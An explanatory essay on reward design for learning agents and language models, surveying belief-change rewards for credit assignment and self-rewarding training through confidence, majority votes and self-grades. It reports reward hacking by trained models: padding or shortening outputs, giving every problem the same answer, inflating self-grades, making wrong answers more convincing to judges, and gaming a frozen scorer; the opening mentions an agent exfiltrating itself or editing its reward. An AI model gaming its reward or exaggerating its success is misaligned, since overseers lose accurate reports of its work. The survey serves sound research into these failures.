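Even an outside reward arrives only after the agent has acted. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that if the agent planned to smuggle a copy of itself out of the lab or edit the reward function, any later correction to its value function is "already too late".

The same problem arises with ordinary damage. Suppose the robot can either overhaul a pump or flush it at full pressure, which it has never tried. It correctly estimates a success rate of 0.9 for overhauling. It estimates 0.95 for flushing, so it chooses to flush, but the true rate is 0.5 and a failure bursts the casing. An inspector's report could teach other robots to avoid flushing, but it would not save this pump. The optimizer's curse makes such choices more likely, because estimates for unfamiliar plans tend to be noisier, and noisier estimates are more often the highest.

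A designer therefore has to improve the estimate before the agent acts on it. The agent can use resources to gather evidence, ask someone who knows more, or assume the worst about what it cannot check.

### Paying for evidence

In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Krueger, Evans and colleagues study agents that see their reward only if they accept a penalty. A sensible agent would accept it when the long-term value of the information exceeds the penalty. But calculating that value is intractable even in very simple problems, so the agent has to use rules of thumb.

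The agent may also have to do something unrewarding before it can see any reward. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a small coin lies near the agent and a large one lies farther away, but the agent can see what coins are worth only after pressing a button. An agent that assumes the best about everything unknown gives both coins the same high value, so it takes the nearer one and never learns about the other.

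In another of Mohammedalamen and Bowling's experiments, the watering robot could check its reward at any step for a penalty of 0.2. With a learned reward model, it soon stopped checking and watered well. A version that treated unseen rewards as 0 kept checking at every step. The robot could safely stop because it had already seen the rewards for the plants it would meet, whereas it had not seen the rewards for the cacti.

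An overconfident agent also pays too little for inspections. Suppose the pump robot would normally stop after one repair, but it can pay an inspector to open the pump first. If the pump is still broken, a second repair succeeds 75% of the time and costs 0.2, for an expected gain of 0.55. If the robot's estimate that the pump works is p, the inspection is worth (1 − p) × 0.55 to it. At p = 0.8 the robot would pay up to 0.11, and at p = 0.99 only 0.0055. If the true chance is 0.5, the inspection is worth 0.275 in both cases. Because a more overconfident robot will pay less for an inspection, the designer should schedule some inspections regardless of the robot's estimate.

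### Asking for help

An agent can also ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) analyzes an agent that does this and otherwise follows an ordinary learning method. Under standard assumptions, its average regret per step shrinks to zero even though some errors are permanent, and it asks for help less and less often.

A guarantee about average risk is not enough when one mistake can be catastrophic. If the chance of catastrophe averages 0.01 per step over 10,000 steps, the per-step chances sum to 100, and a catastrophe is almost certain. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore proves that the sum of the chances goes to zero, not just their average.

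This protection takes a mentor's time, and it works only if the mentor knows better than the agent. Kosoy proposes a similar advisor for agents that could be destroyed, but these agents avoid only the traps their advisor knows about. The agent must also recognize when a situation is unfamiliar. The watering robot might not have asked about cacti, because its reward model treated them like familiar plants.

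### Assuming the worst

When nobody can check a reward, the agent can assume it is as low as possible. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent with three doors. One leads to a snake, one to gold bars, and one to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never see what the third door brings. After enough attempts to find out, the agent assumes a snake and takes the gold, even if the treasure is really there.

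In one simulated grid, some squares carried a hidden penalty of 10. An earlier method started with random guesses about these squares and kept visiting them because nothing corrected the guesses. The cautious agent learned to avoid them. But it has to try hard enough to see each reward before it gives up, which can take a long time. When the rewards were visible only 5% of the time, it learned much more slowly.

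Mohammedalamen and Bowling tried a milder form of caution. They trained 500 reward models on the same data from different random starting points. Models that agree about familiar plants may disagree about new ones, so the robot repeatedly sampled ten models and planned for the worst of them. In the robot's input, the code for one new kind of plant was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus. The ordinary robot watered this plant about four times per episode, more often than it watered the familiar plants in the left half of the room. The cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often and watered the familiar plants slightly more. If the new plants had needed water, the cautious robot would have left them dry. The method also fails when all the models make the same mistake, since planning for the worst of them then adds no caution.

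## Has a change in belief worked as a reward for language models?

Language-model training often avoids the problem of an uncorrected estimate because the designers know the right answer to each practice task. They hide that answer from the model and can reward the model for becoming more confident in it, while ignoring its confidence in anything else. Several teams have tried this or something similar since 2025, and in their tests it usually worked better than rewarding the final result alone.

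### Which step deserves the credit?

A language-model agent works in turns. It writes a message or command, reads the reply and continues. Credit assignment means working out how much each step contributed to the final result. Zhang surveys 69 papers on credit assignment and related techniques from January 2024 to July 2026. According to Zhang, the first methods for language models addressed how to spread one final reward over thousands of reasoning tokens. They included 2024 work on models that score individual reasoning steps. A hard competition problem can take 23,000 tokens of reasoning, and an agent's task can take more than 100 turns.

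A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), doesn't separate the steps at all. The model attempts the same task several times, and the program gives attempt i the score:

A_i = (R_i − average R) / standard deviation of R

Here R_i is the reward for attempt i, and all its tokens receive the same score. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each token in a success gets 1.73 and each token in a failure gets −0.58, including those in any good moves. If all 16 fail with the same reward, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing.

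Dou (2026) recorded an extreme case in *CIGPO* while training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by reading documents. After 50 training steps, its answers scored 0.430 for word overlap with the correct ones. By step 150, every output was malformed and received the same penalty of −2, so GRPO had no differences to learn from and the model never recovered. Dou compared only two attempts at a time, which makes such ties more likely.

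### Learning to play Twenty Questions

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, used changes in belief to reward single turns, a method they call ΔBelief-RL. The model asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, and a second language model that knows the word answers them. The researchers trained two models from the open Qwen3 family, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on 1,000 secret words and tested them on 433 others.

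The program reads the model's belief without asking it to write anything. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. After each turn, the program adds a short prompt beginning "Is the secret" and calculates the probability, b_t, that the model gives to the correct word. The belief signal is the log-ratio of successive beliefs:

ΔBelief_t = log(b_t / b_(t−1)) = log b_t − log b_(t−1)

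Suppose eight words are equally likely and each answer rules out half of those left. The model's belief in the correct word rises from 0.125 to 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Each question earns log 2, or 0.693, because the belief doubles each time. Rewarding the plain difference in probability would give 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the last question would earn four times as much as the first. Wang et al., in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, had earlier rewarded search agents for their own belief updates. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes that reward as the change in the probability of the correct answer at every turn except the last, which receives the outcome reward instead.

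In ΔBelief-RL, the full reward for a turn is:

r_t = outcome + λ × max(ΔBelief_t, 0) + penalties

Every turn of the game receives the outcome, which is 2 for a win and 0 for a loss. The weight λ is 0.1. The penalties discourage long games and repeated or invalid questions. GRPO then compares each turn with the same turn in 15 other games.

Before training, Auzina and colleagues checked that changes in belief tracked progress in the game by having the Qwen3 models read games played by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The Qwen3 models' belief in the correct word rose over the course of a game, and it rose more in games that ended in a win. They also had the models propose eight questions at every turn and kept the one that raised this belief most, which improved success at every model size. This selection method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answer.

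Training produced these success rates on the test words:

| | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Outcome-only baseline | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| ΔBelief-RL | 24.8% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, with about 670 billion parameters, won only 14.4% of games. One likely reason for the improvement is that wins were rare at first. Before reinforcement learning, the larger Qwen3 model lost all eight of its games on 63% of the test words. An outcome reward gives little guidance on such words, but even in a lost game, a change in belief can show which questions helped.

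However, some of ΔBelief-RL's gain over the baseline may come from scoring each turn rather than from rewarding changes in belief, since the baseline gives a whole game one score. In the smaller model, the success rate was 8 points higher than the baseline's, but belief in the correct word grew no faster.

The models also outperformed the outcome-only baseline on tasks they had not trained on. The table shows their lead on a single attempt, in percentage points.

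| Task | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the user's home city | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Identify a murderer among five suspects | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| Diagnose a customer's problem | 5.1 | 11.1 |

In Twenty Questions, the larger model's lead grew to 26 points when Auzina and colleagues allowed 50 questions instead of 20. All these tasks reward a model for asking good questions, so the results show that this skill transfers between such tasks. They don't show that the method would help an agent whose main difficulty is acting.

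### Why did ignoring falls in belief work?

ΔBelief-RL rewards rises in belief and ignores falls, so its rewards don't add up to the overall change in belief. Auzina and colleagues compared five ways of scaling the signal, and the two that ignored falls worked best in training. This is surprising because a robot that repairs a pump could earn such a reward repeatedly by loosening a valve and repairing the pump again.

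Twenty Questions makes that trick difficult. The model doesn't know the secret word, so it can't deliberately lower its belief in that word. The training method also gives a turn no credit for rises in belief on later turns, so a question that lowers belief isn't rewarded for making them possible.

If the answers are truthful, a perfect Bayesian player's belief in the correct word would never fall. Bayes' rule multiplies that belief by P(answer | word) / P(answer). For the secret word, the truthful answer has probability 1, and P(answer) is at most 1, so the belief rises or stays the same. Ignoring falls in belief would therefore not change this player's reward.

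The pump robot's estimate behaves differently because it measures belief in a hoped-for outcome that may be false. An honest look at the gauge changes that estimate by 0 on average. If a program instead knew the pump's true condition and rewarded the robot for the log-ratio of its belief in that condition, a look would earn 0.248 on average, starting from a belief of 0.8 that the pump works. In Twenty Questions the task is to find out the answer, but here the robot would be rewarded for finding out whether the pump works even if it never repaired it.

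Falls in belief during real games come from the model's mistakes or from misleading answers. In two sample games with the secret word "honeycrisp", the answering model said in one that the word was a type of tree or large plant, and in the other that it was not a type of tree. If falls counted, a good question could lose reward because of a bad answer. Auzina and colleagues report raw changes from about −22 to 24, and explain that large negative values can overwhelm the outcome reward. With a weight of 0.1, the largest fall would subtract 2.2 from the reward, more than a win adds.

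They also tried squeezing the signal into a fixed range, which kept decreases in belief but limited their size. This did worse too, but it also compressed the differences between large and small changes. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether decreases should count when the answers are reliable or when a designer limits only the most extreme values.

Ignoring falls in belief also removes a protection against overconfidence. Suppose a model starts with a belief of 0.5 in each of two words, and the evidence justifies moving to 0.7 and 0.3. It could instead move to 0.99 and 0.01.

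| | Average reward if falls count | Average reward if falls are ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Justified belief, 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Exaggerated belief, 0.99 | −0.70 | 0.48 |

Exaggerating its belief increases the model's reward only if falls in belief aren't counted. When they are, exaggeration reduces the reward because the model is badly wrong three times in ten. ΔBelief-RL doesn't train this exaggeration directly, because it trains how the model writes questions and measures the belief with a separate prompt. But the same network produces the questions and the belief, so training could still affect the belief, and a higher success rate wouldn't show whether the model had become overconfident.

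A reward can count falls in belief and still train a model well. *TIPS* (Xie et al.) rewards a search agent for increasing the likelihood that a separate teacher model assigns to the correct answer. It uses potential-based shaping, so the bonuses cancel and the best policy stays the same. With TIPS, a 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match score was 11.8% higher than with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm. TIPS and ΔBelief-RL used different training tasks, so the results don't show which treatment of falls is better.

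### The answer key and the outcome reward

In Twenty Questions, training worked well with weights of 0.05 and 0.1 on the belief reward but collapsed at 0.5 or more. Auzina and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the belief reward. At a weight of 0.1, a belief reward of 24 adds 2.4 to the total reward, close to the 2 for winning. At 0.5 it adds 12, so the outcome of the game hardly matters. The collapse may have come from unstable training, or from a model that increased its belief at the expense of winning, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

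The answer key and the outcome reward both seem necessary because they prevent different failures. With the answer key, the model gets no reward for becoming sure of a wrong word. But it could still get nearly all the belief reward by giving the correct word a probability of 0.99 and never guessing it, so the outcome reward encourages guessing.

Dou's experiment shows that a model can assign more probability to the correct answer and still answer wrongly. CIGPO also uses the log-ratio for the correct answer, along with a reward for the final answer. The correct answer's log-probability rose by an average of 4.06 in attempts that ended in a correct answer and 2.10 in attempts that ended in a wrong one. Between training steps 100 and 200, Dou raised the weight on the belief reward from 0.2 to 0.3. Malformed answers rose from 4.4% to 12.3% and exact matches fell from 24.2% to 15.0%, although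 the word-overlap score kept improving. This was one small run, so the change in weight may not be the cause.

CIGPO measures the belief using a frozen copy of the model, while ΔBelief-RL uses the model being trained. Freezing the copy prevents training from altering the belief that determines the reward, but the evidence useful to the frozen copy may differ from the evidence useful to the model being trained.

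Neither the answer key nor the outcome reward can fix a lenient judge. In both "honeycrisp" games, the trained model won with a question that named several kinds of apple. Listing examples gives the model more than one guess per turn. It may also raise the measured belief, because language models tend to give higher probability to words they have just seen. Two games are too few to show how much this contributed. Auzina and colleagues also replaced the answering model with each of two larger ones in turn. The success rate was 35.7% with the original model in that test, and 31.2% and 37.6% with the larger ones, so the trained model had not just learned the quirks of one answering model.

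They also acknowledge that the method needs a single reference answer. When several solutions are acceptable, rewarding belief in one may discourage the others. On subjective questions, the probability of a fixed answer may not reflect what the model believes. Many domains also have no reference answers to train on.

### Judging success instead of an answer

In some tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it on a table, the agent has no answer to guess, but a program can check whether it finished. *AgentOPSD* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly each action points to success. SCALE, the method in *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026), trains a separate predictor of success. ReBel, the method in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), has the agent write down what it believes about its surroundings.

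| Method | Where the belief comes from | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| ΔBelief-RL | The trained model's probability for the correct answer | Answer key and final outcome |
| AgentOPSD | The trained model's scores for its own actions, with and without a hint | Success rate of the group and final outcome |
| SCALE | A predictor trained on past successes and failures | Final outcome and a reliability weight |
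| ReBel | Statements the trained model writes | Later observations and final outcome |

AgentOPSD gives the model a written hint about useful subgoals, which it sees only during training. After an attempt, the program calculates how probable each action would have been with and without the hint:

e_k = log[P(action k | history, hint) / P(action k | history)]

If the hint makes the action more probable, the action counts as evidence of success. The belief starts at the share of attempts in the group that succeeded, and the program updates it in log-odds, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p):

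log-odds after turn k = starting log-odds + e_k + γe_(k−1) + γ²e_(k−2) + …

With γ at 0.95, older evidence gradually counts for less. The same evidence changes the belief most when the result is still uncertain. For example, evidence of 1 on the first turn raises a belief of 0.5 to 0.73, but a belief of 0.9 only to 0.96.

The outcome then decides whether the whole attempt receives a positive or negative score, and the changes in belief only adjust the size of each turn's score. Turns that raised belief get more credit in a successful attempt and less blame in a failed one. At the settings used, the adjustment keeps each score between half and one and a half times its original size, so a rise in belief can't turn a failed attempt's negative score into a positive one.

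On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, AgentOPSD succeeded 89.1% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 81.2% for GRPO. This advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed either of the method's links to real results. Success fell to 80.5% when they stopped using the outcome to interpret the direction of belief changes, and to 78.9% when they removed the group's success rate as the starting point.

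Wang and colleagues treat the belief as "relative support" for success, not a calibrated probability. The belief also can't show that an action helped. A hint may make an action more probable because successful agents usually take it, even if the action achieved nothing in this attempt. Zhang warns against treating predictions of success as measures of what caused it. A researcher can measure an action's effect by returning to the same state, trying a different action and comparing the results.

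### How reliable is a predictor of success?

Liu and colleagues tested an ordinary PPO critic, the part of the program that predicts future reward, in this way. They stopped tasks partway through, tried several next actions, and completed the task several times after each one. They checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the real results. For decisions far from the end of a task, its accuracy was close to chance.

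SCALE keeps the critic's prediction of future reward and adds a prediction p_t of whether the task will succeed. It learns this from the actual results of past attempts. The change at each step is δ_t = p_(t+1) − p_t, and the program replaces the final prediction with the real outcome, 1 or 0. An action's credit includes later changes too:

credit_t = δ_t + λ_S δ_(t+1) + λ_S² δ_(t+2) + …

If λ_S is 0, only the immediate change counts. If it is 1, the middle predictions cancel, so the credit is the real outcome minus p_t. A higher λ_S gives the outcome more influence over the credit for early actions.

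The program also reduces this credit when the predictor is unreliable. It weights the credit by the product of two numbers. The first measures how the predictor's mean squared error compares with that of always predicting the average success rate. The second measures how well the predictions follow the differences between successes and failures.

If half of all attempts succeed, always predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25. A predictor with no overall bias and an error of 0.15 scores 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4 on both measures, which gives it a weight of 0.16. If its probabilities were all 0.15 too high, the first score would drop to 0.31 and the weight to 0.12. General overconfidence therefore reduces the influence of the belief changes.

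Liu and colleagues tested versions of SCALE on BFCL-v4 and AppWorld, two sets of tasks that require tools. The scores are percentages averaged over four attempts.

| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 51.75 | 49.12 |
| No reliability weight | 48.00 | 45.83 |
| No credit from changes in predicted success | 46.25 | 43.97 |
| Credit from the immediate change only | 39.75 | 31.14 |
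| No prediction of future reward | 29.75 | 20.18 |
| Ordinary PPO | 36.25 | 26.68 |

The version that used only the immediate change is the closest to a belief-change reward, and it did worse than giving no credit for changes in predicted success. Adding later changes, which bring in the real outcome, made it do better than giving no credit. Without the prediction of future reward, the agent did worse than ordinary PPO. Most of SCALE's advantage over PPO remained when no credit was given for belief changes, so learning to predict success may have helped mainly by improving the critic.

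Liu and colleagues' own test exposes a weakness in the reliability weight. The weight measures a critic's average accuracy over many moments in many attempts, but a critic can predict well on average and still rank two possible actions wrongly.

### Checking beliefs against what happens next

ReBel checks an agent's beliefs before the task ends. At each step, the agent marks a list of statements about its surroundings as true or false, then reasons and acts. If it believes a key is in a box and finds the box empty, the program counts that belief as wrong. The reward is the share of checkable statements that the next observation supports, so three correct statements out of four give a reward of 0.75. When evidence arrives later, the program credits the step at which the agent formed the belief.

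This rewards accuracy instead of optimism, so an agent is not penalized for correctly expecting bad news. The agent could still collect reward by staying where nothing changes, much like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent. That did not happen on ALFWorld, where Tang and colleagues found that the average attempt fell from 29.9 steps to 9.2 during training.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ReBel succeeded on 93.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues added ReBel's parts one at a time, starting from GRPO at 60.9%. Having the agent write down its beliefs raised success to 78.1%. Comparing steps taken under the same stated belief raised it to 93.0%, and adding the reward for accurate beliefs raised it to 96.9%. The last gain of 3.9 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 4.1 points across three training runs of the full method,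 so it may be due to chance.

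## What happens when a model is rewarded for its own confidence with no answer key?

An answer key stops a model from earning reward by becoming sure of a wrong answer. But keys are expensive to write, and the hardest problems may have no known answers. Since 2025, several teams have therefore trained models on signals that need no key, such as the model's certainty, the agreement among its answers, or the grade it gives its own work. These signals can rise when the model favors any answer more strongly, whereas ΔBelief-RL measures the probability the model gives to an answer the designers know is right. Most of these signals also reward the level of the model's belief rather than the change in it.

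A reward for certainty would be the same whether the pump robot was sure that the pump is broken or sure that it works. After the repair, an honest look at the gauge would raise the larger of the robot's two probabilities from 0.80 to 0.90 on average, so this reward encourages the robot to gather evidence. A language model working alone on a math problem has no gauge, and it can become more certain either by reasoning better or just by giving more probability to the answer it already favors.

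### How can a program score confidence?

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty. It measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the n positions in its output:

self-certainty = −[1 / (n × |V|)] × Σ_i Σ_j log(|V| × p_ij)

Here |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and p_ij is the probability of token j at position i. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0. Probabilities of 0.85 for one token and 0.05 for each of the others score 0.90, while 0.97 for one and 0.01 for each of the others score 2.08. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so a wrong answer can score as high as a right one.

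Other signals have different formulas and shortcuts. In the table, p_i is the probability of the token the model wrote at position i, and H_i = −Σ_j p_ij log p_ij is the entropy at that position, a measure of uncertainty.

| Signal | Reward | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | −(1/n) Σ_i H_i | Repeat predictable text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/n) Σ_i log p_i | Repeat predictable text |
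| Probability | p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n | Write very little |
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer is the most common among several attempts, otherwise 0 | Give every problem the same answer |
| Self-grade | The grade g that the model gives itself | Always give the top grade |

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the first three shortcuts in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on about 17,000 competition problems. Each extra token multiplies the probability reward by a number below 1, so the model learned to write less. The entropy rewards are averages, so a model can improve them by padding its answer with predictable text. The model declined more slowly when trained with self-certainty or majority voting.

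### The early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 7,500 math problems. They compared rewards based on self-certainty, majority voting, and matching the true answers. The scores are percentages on two math benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH500) and two programming benchmarks (LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O).

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
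| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers in math, and better in programming, which the training did not include. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. Before training, that model mostly produced repetitive nonsense in reply to chat-style prompts, so much of the gain came from learning to respond properly.

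Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority voting among 32 attempts to train a 7-billion-parameter math model. The model's peak accuracy on unseen competition problems was about double its starting accuracy. On two of three training sets, majority voting matched training on true answers. On the third and hardest, the model reached 75% of the final performance that true answers gave, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse.

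### Better answers, sharper answers or empty confidence?

Suppose a model attempts each of 100 problems many times. Its most common answer is right on 60 problems, and a single attempt is right half the time. Training could raise the agreement among its attempts in quite different ways.

| | Agreement | Single-attempt accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 50% | 60% |
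| Better answers | 80% | 65% | 75% |
| Sharper versions of the old answers | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| The same answer to every problem | 100% | 2% | 2% |

A sharper model gives its old majority answer every time, which improves its single-attempt accuracy but doesn't let it solve any new problems. A designer who measured only that accuracy might mistake sharpening for better reasoning, and one who measured only agreement between attempts would prefer a model that gives every problem the same answer. To tell these cases apart, the designer needs the correct answers to at least a sample of problems, and has to compare single-attempt accuracy and accuracy over several attempts before and after training.

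Formatting can also make a model look more capable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several Qwen models on certainty rewards. Accuracy generally improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below where it started. For one 3-billion-parameter model, they separated the correctness of its answers on MATH500 from their format:

| Training steps | Right answer in the right format | Right answer in any format |
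|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

By step 20, the model had learned to put its answers where the grading program could find them, but it solved no more problems. By step 40, it solved fewer. The paper's text gives this last figure as 235, but the separate counts in its table add up to 261. The model also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward corrects underconfidence and then causes overconfidence.

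He et al. looked for sharpening directly by training a model separately on each of 25 problems. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's original preference, right or wrong. On the other three, it changed two answers from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Yet training on many problems can do more than sharpen. *TTRL* (2025) trained models by majority vote on the test questions, without their answers, and reported higher accuracy than majority voting had achieved before training. A later test by He and colleagues repeated this with a 7-billion-parameter math model and 30 competition problems. Before training, a majority vote among 1,024 attempts was right 50.8% of the time. Afterwards, single attempts were right 68.1% of the time, which sharpening alone can't explain. They also mention concerns that test problems may have leaked into some models' earlier training data,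 which could exaggerate such gains.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that training with an answer key also makes models severely overconfident, so researchers need to compare confidence with accuracy whether or not the reward uses a key.

### How can wrong votes teach right answers?

In training by majority vote, the model treats its own opinion as evidence. He and colleagues show that if the program also penalizes the model for moving away from its previous version, with weight β, the best response to one round of rewards is:

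new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

With β = 1, a probability of 0.6 would rise to 0.80 after one full round and 0.92 after two. The pump robot's odds grew the same way when it kept reading a jammed gauge. Real training moves only part of the way each round, but He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and each round strengthens it.

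*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes majorities that are wrong by bad luck from those that are wrong because the model favors the wrong answer. More attempts reduce the first kind of error but make the second more likely. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one 60% of the time. Increasing the number of attempts from three to 15 lowers the chance of a wrong vote from 0.35 to 0.21. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the same increase raises that chance from 0.65 to 0.79.

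Even so, wrong votes do surprisingly little harm at first. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to training in batches. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so each training step combines the signals from the whole batch. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own signal accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on an estimated 82% of them.

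This works because different mistakes push the model in different directions and largely cancel, while the signals from correct answers reinforce each other. When Wilson and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30% of the true rewards, the direction of the update didn't change. When they instead reversed the same share by rule, flipping the rewards for the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the errors no longer canceled and the update lost its original direction. On five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, majority voting and true answers gave the same expected direction before training. Small differences still added up over the full training runs they compared, and the model trained on true answers performed better at the end.

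### Why does training collapse?

Errors stop canceling once the model makes the same mistake in every attempt. After Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed, it wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. The agreement reward rose sharply as accuracy fell. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. It received full reward because all its attempts agreed.

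Adjusting the training settings delays collapse but rarely prevents it. He et al. varied four settings for each of five rewards based on certainty or agreement, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The number of training problems made a bigger difference. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more.

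Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, and its preference between them is z_i = u_i + λv. The part u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared part. A shared part might be a general habit of answering 0. With N problems, each preference changes on average in proportion to:

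F(z_i) / N + λ² × (average of F over all problems)

F is the push towards a problem's current majority answer. If half the problems favor each answer, these pushes average to zero and the shared part has no effect. But a small chance imbalance grows while the model is undecided, which for votes among three attempts means giving its favored answers a probability below about 0.79. More problems mean less training on each, so the model stays undecided for longer and the imbalance has more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, collapse begins at about:

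N = 2.6 / (λ² × log[F_max / F_start])

F_start is the size of the push when training begins, and F_max is the largest it can be. If the favored answers start with probability 0.62, the threshold is about 500 problems when λ is 0.1 and about 130 when λ is 0.2.

Nobody has measured λ for a full-sized language model, so these figures only illustrate the formula. But Ding trained a small neural network of the same general type and found that removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. Predictions based on the network before training underestimated how often it would collapse.

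Larger models are not clearly safer. Zhao and colleagues report consistent gains from rewarding self-certainty in models of up to 14 billion parameters. But in He and colleagues' tests of majority voting, a 4-billion-parameter model collapsed sooner than a 1.7-billion-parameter one from the same family. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that models with 14 and 32 billion parameters still exploit a weak outside grader. None of these experiments trained a leading commercial model.

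### Do models inflate their own grades?

A self-grade is even easier to exploit, because the model writes the number that becomes its reward. If its honest grades would average less than 1, it gets more reward by always writing 1, whatever the quality of its work.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports a test of this in which Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B summarized news articles, did single-digit arithmetic and judged whether film reviews were positive. In one version of the training, the grade a model gave its own work was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of its work. Any extra grade inflation in the first version therefore came from the link between grade and reward.

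Grade inflation is the model's average grade for its own work minus its average measured accuracy. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward and near zero or negative when it didn't. Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Its accuracy was 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward and the model gave no grades. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of its answers right, so a model can learn a task while exaggerating its success.

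The outside measure for summaries was word overlap with a reference summary. A good summary can use different words and score poorly, so some of the 0.55 may come from the measure rather than overconfidence. The extra 0.37 is better evidence of the reward's effect, because the same measure was applied to both versions.

A model can also win approval by making its mistakes more convincing. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate rose with it.

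Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. This matters because the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When models could reason, their accuracy before training was 76% to 88%, and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. The danger is therefore greatest on problems a model usually gets wrong, and designers are also most likely to lack an answer key for those problems.

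Other judges were almost as easy to fool. A Llama model accepted 57% of the wrong answers after training, up from 48% before, and a larger Qwen model accepted 77%, up from 57%. Even when three models from different companies all had to agree, they accepted 55%.

Self-grading can work better when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He et al. trained models on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The models judged their own expressions, and their accuracy on the puzzle kept improving. Their judgments became less reliable around training step 200 but then recovered.

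### What keeps the reward tied to correct answers?

Using a frozen model to supply the reward has failed in one experiment and worked in another, depending on what the frozen model does. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy to score self-certainty, the model being trained learned after about 100 steps to add an easy, already solved problem to the end of each answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model avoided this in their experiment. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on each problem and used those votes as fixed labels. This stabilized training and worked about as well as repeating the vote each time.

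The difference probably arises because a frozen scorer rates any text the model writes, including tricks nobody anticipated, while a fixed label rewards only one answer to each problem. With fixed labels, a model can't raise its reward by giving every problem the same answer, though it can still learn the original model's mistakes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses labels from a copy of the model that changes slowly during training. The method remained stable in tests where three other self-rewarding methods collapsed.

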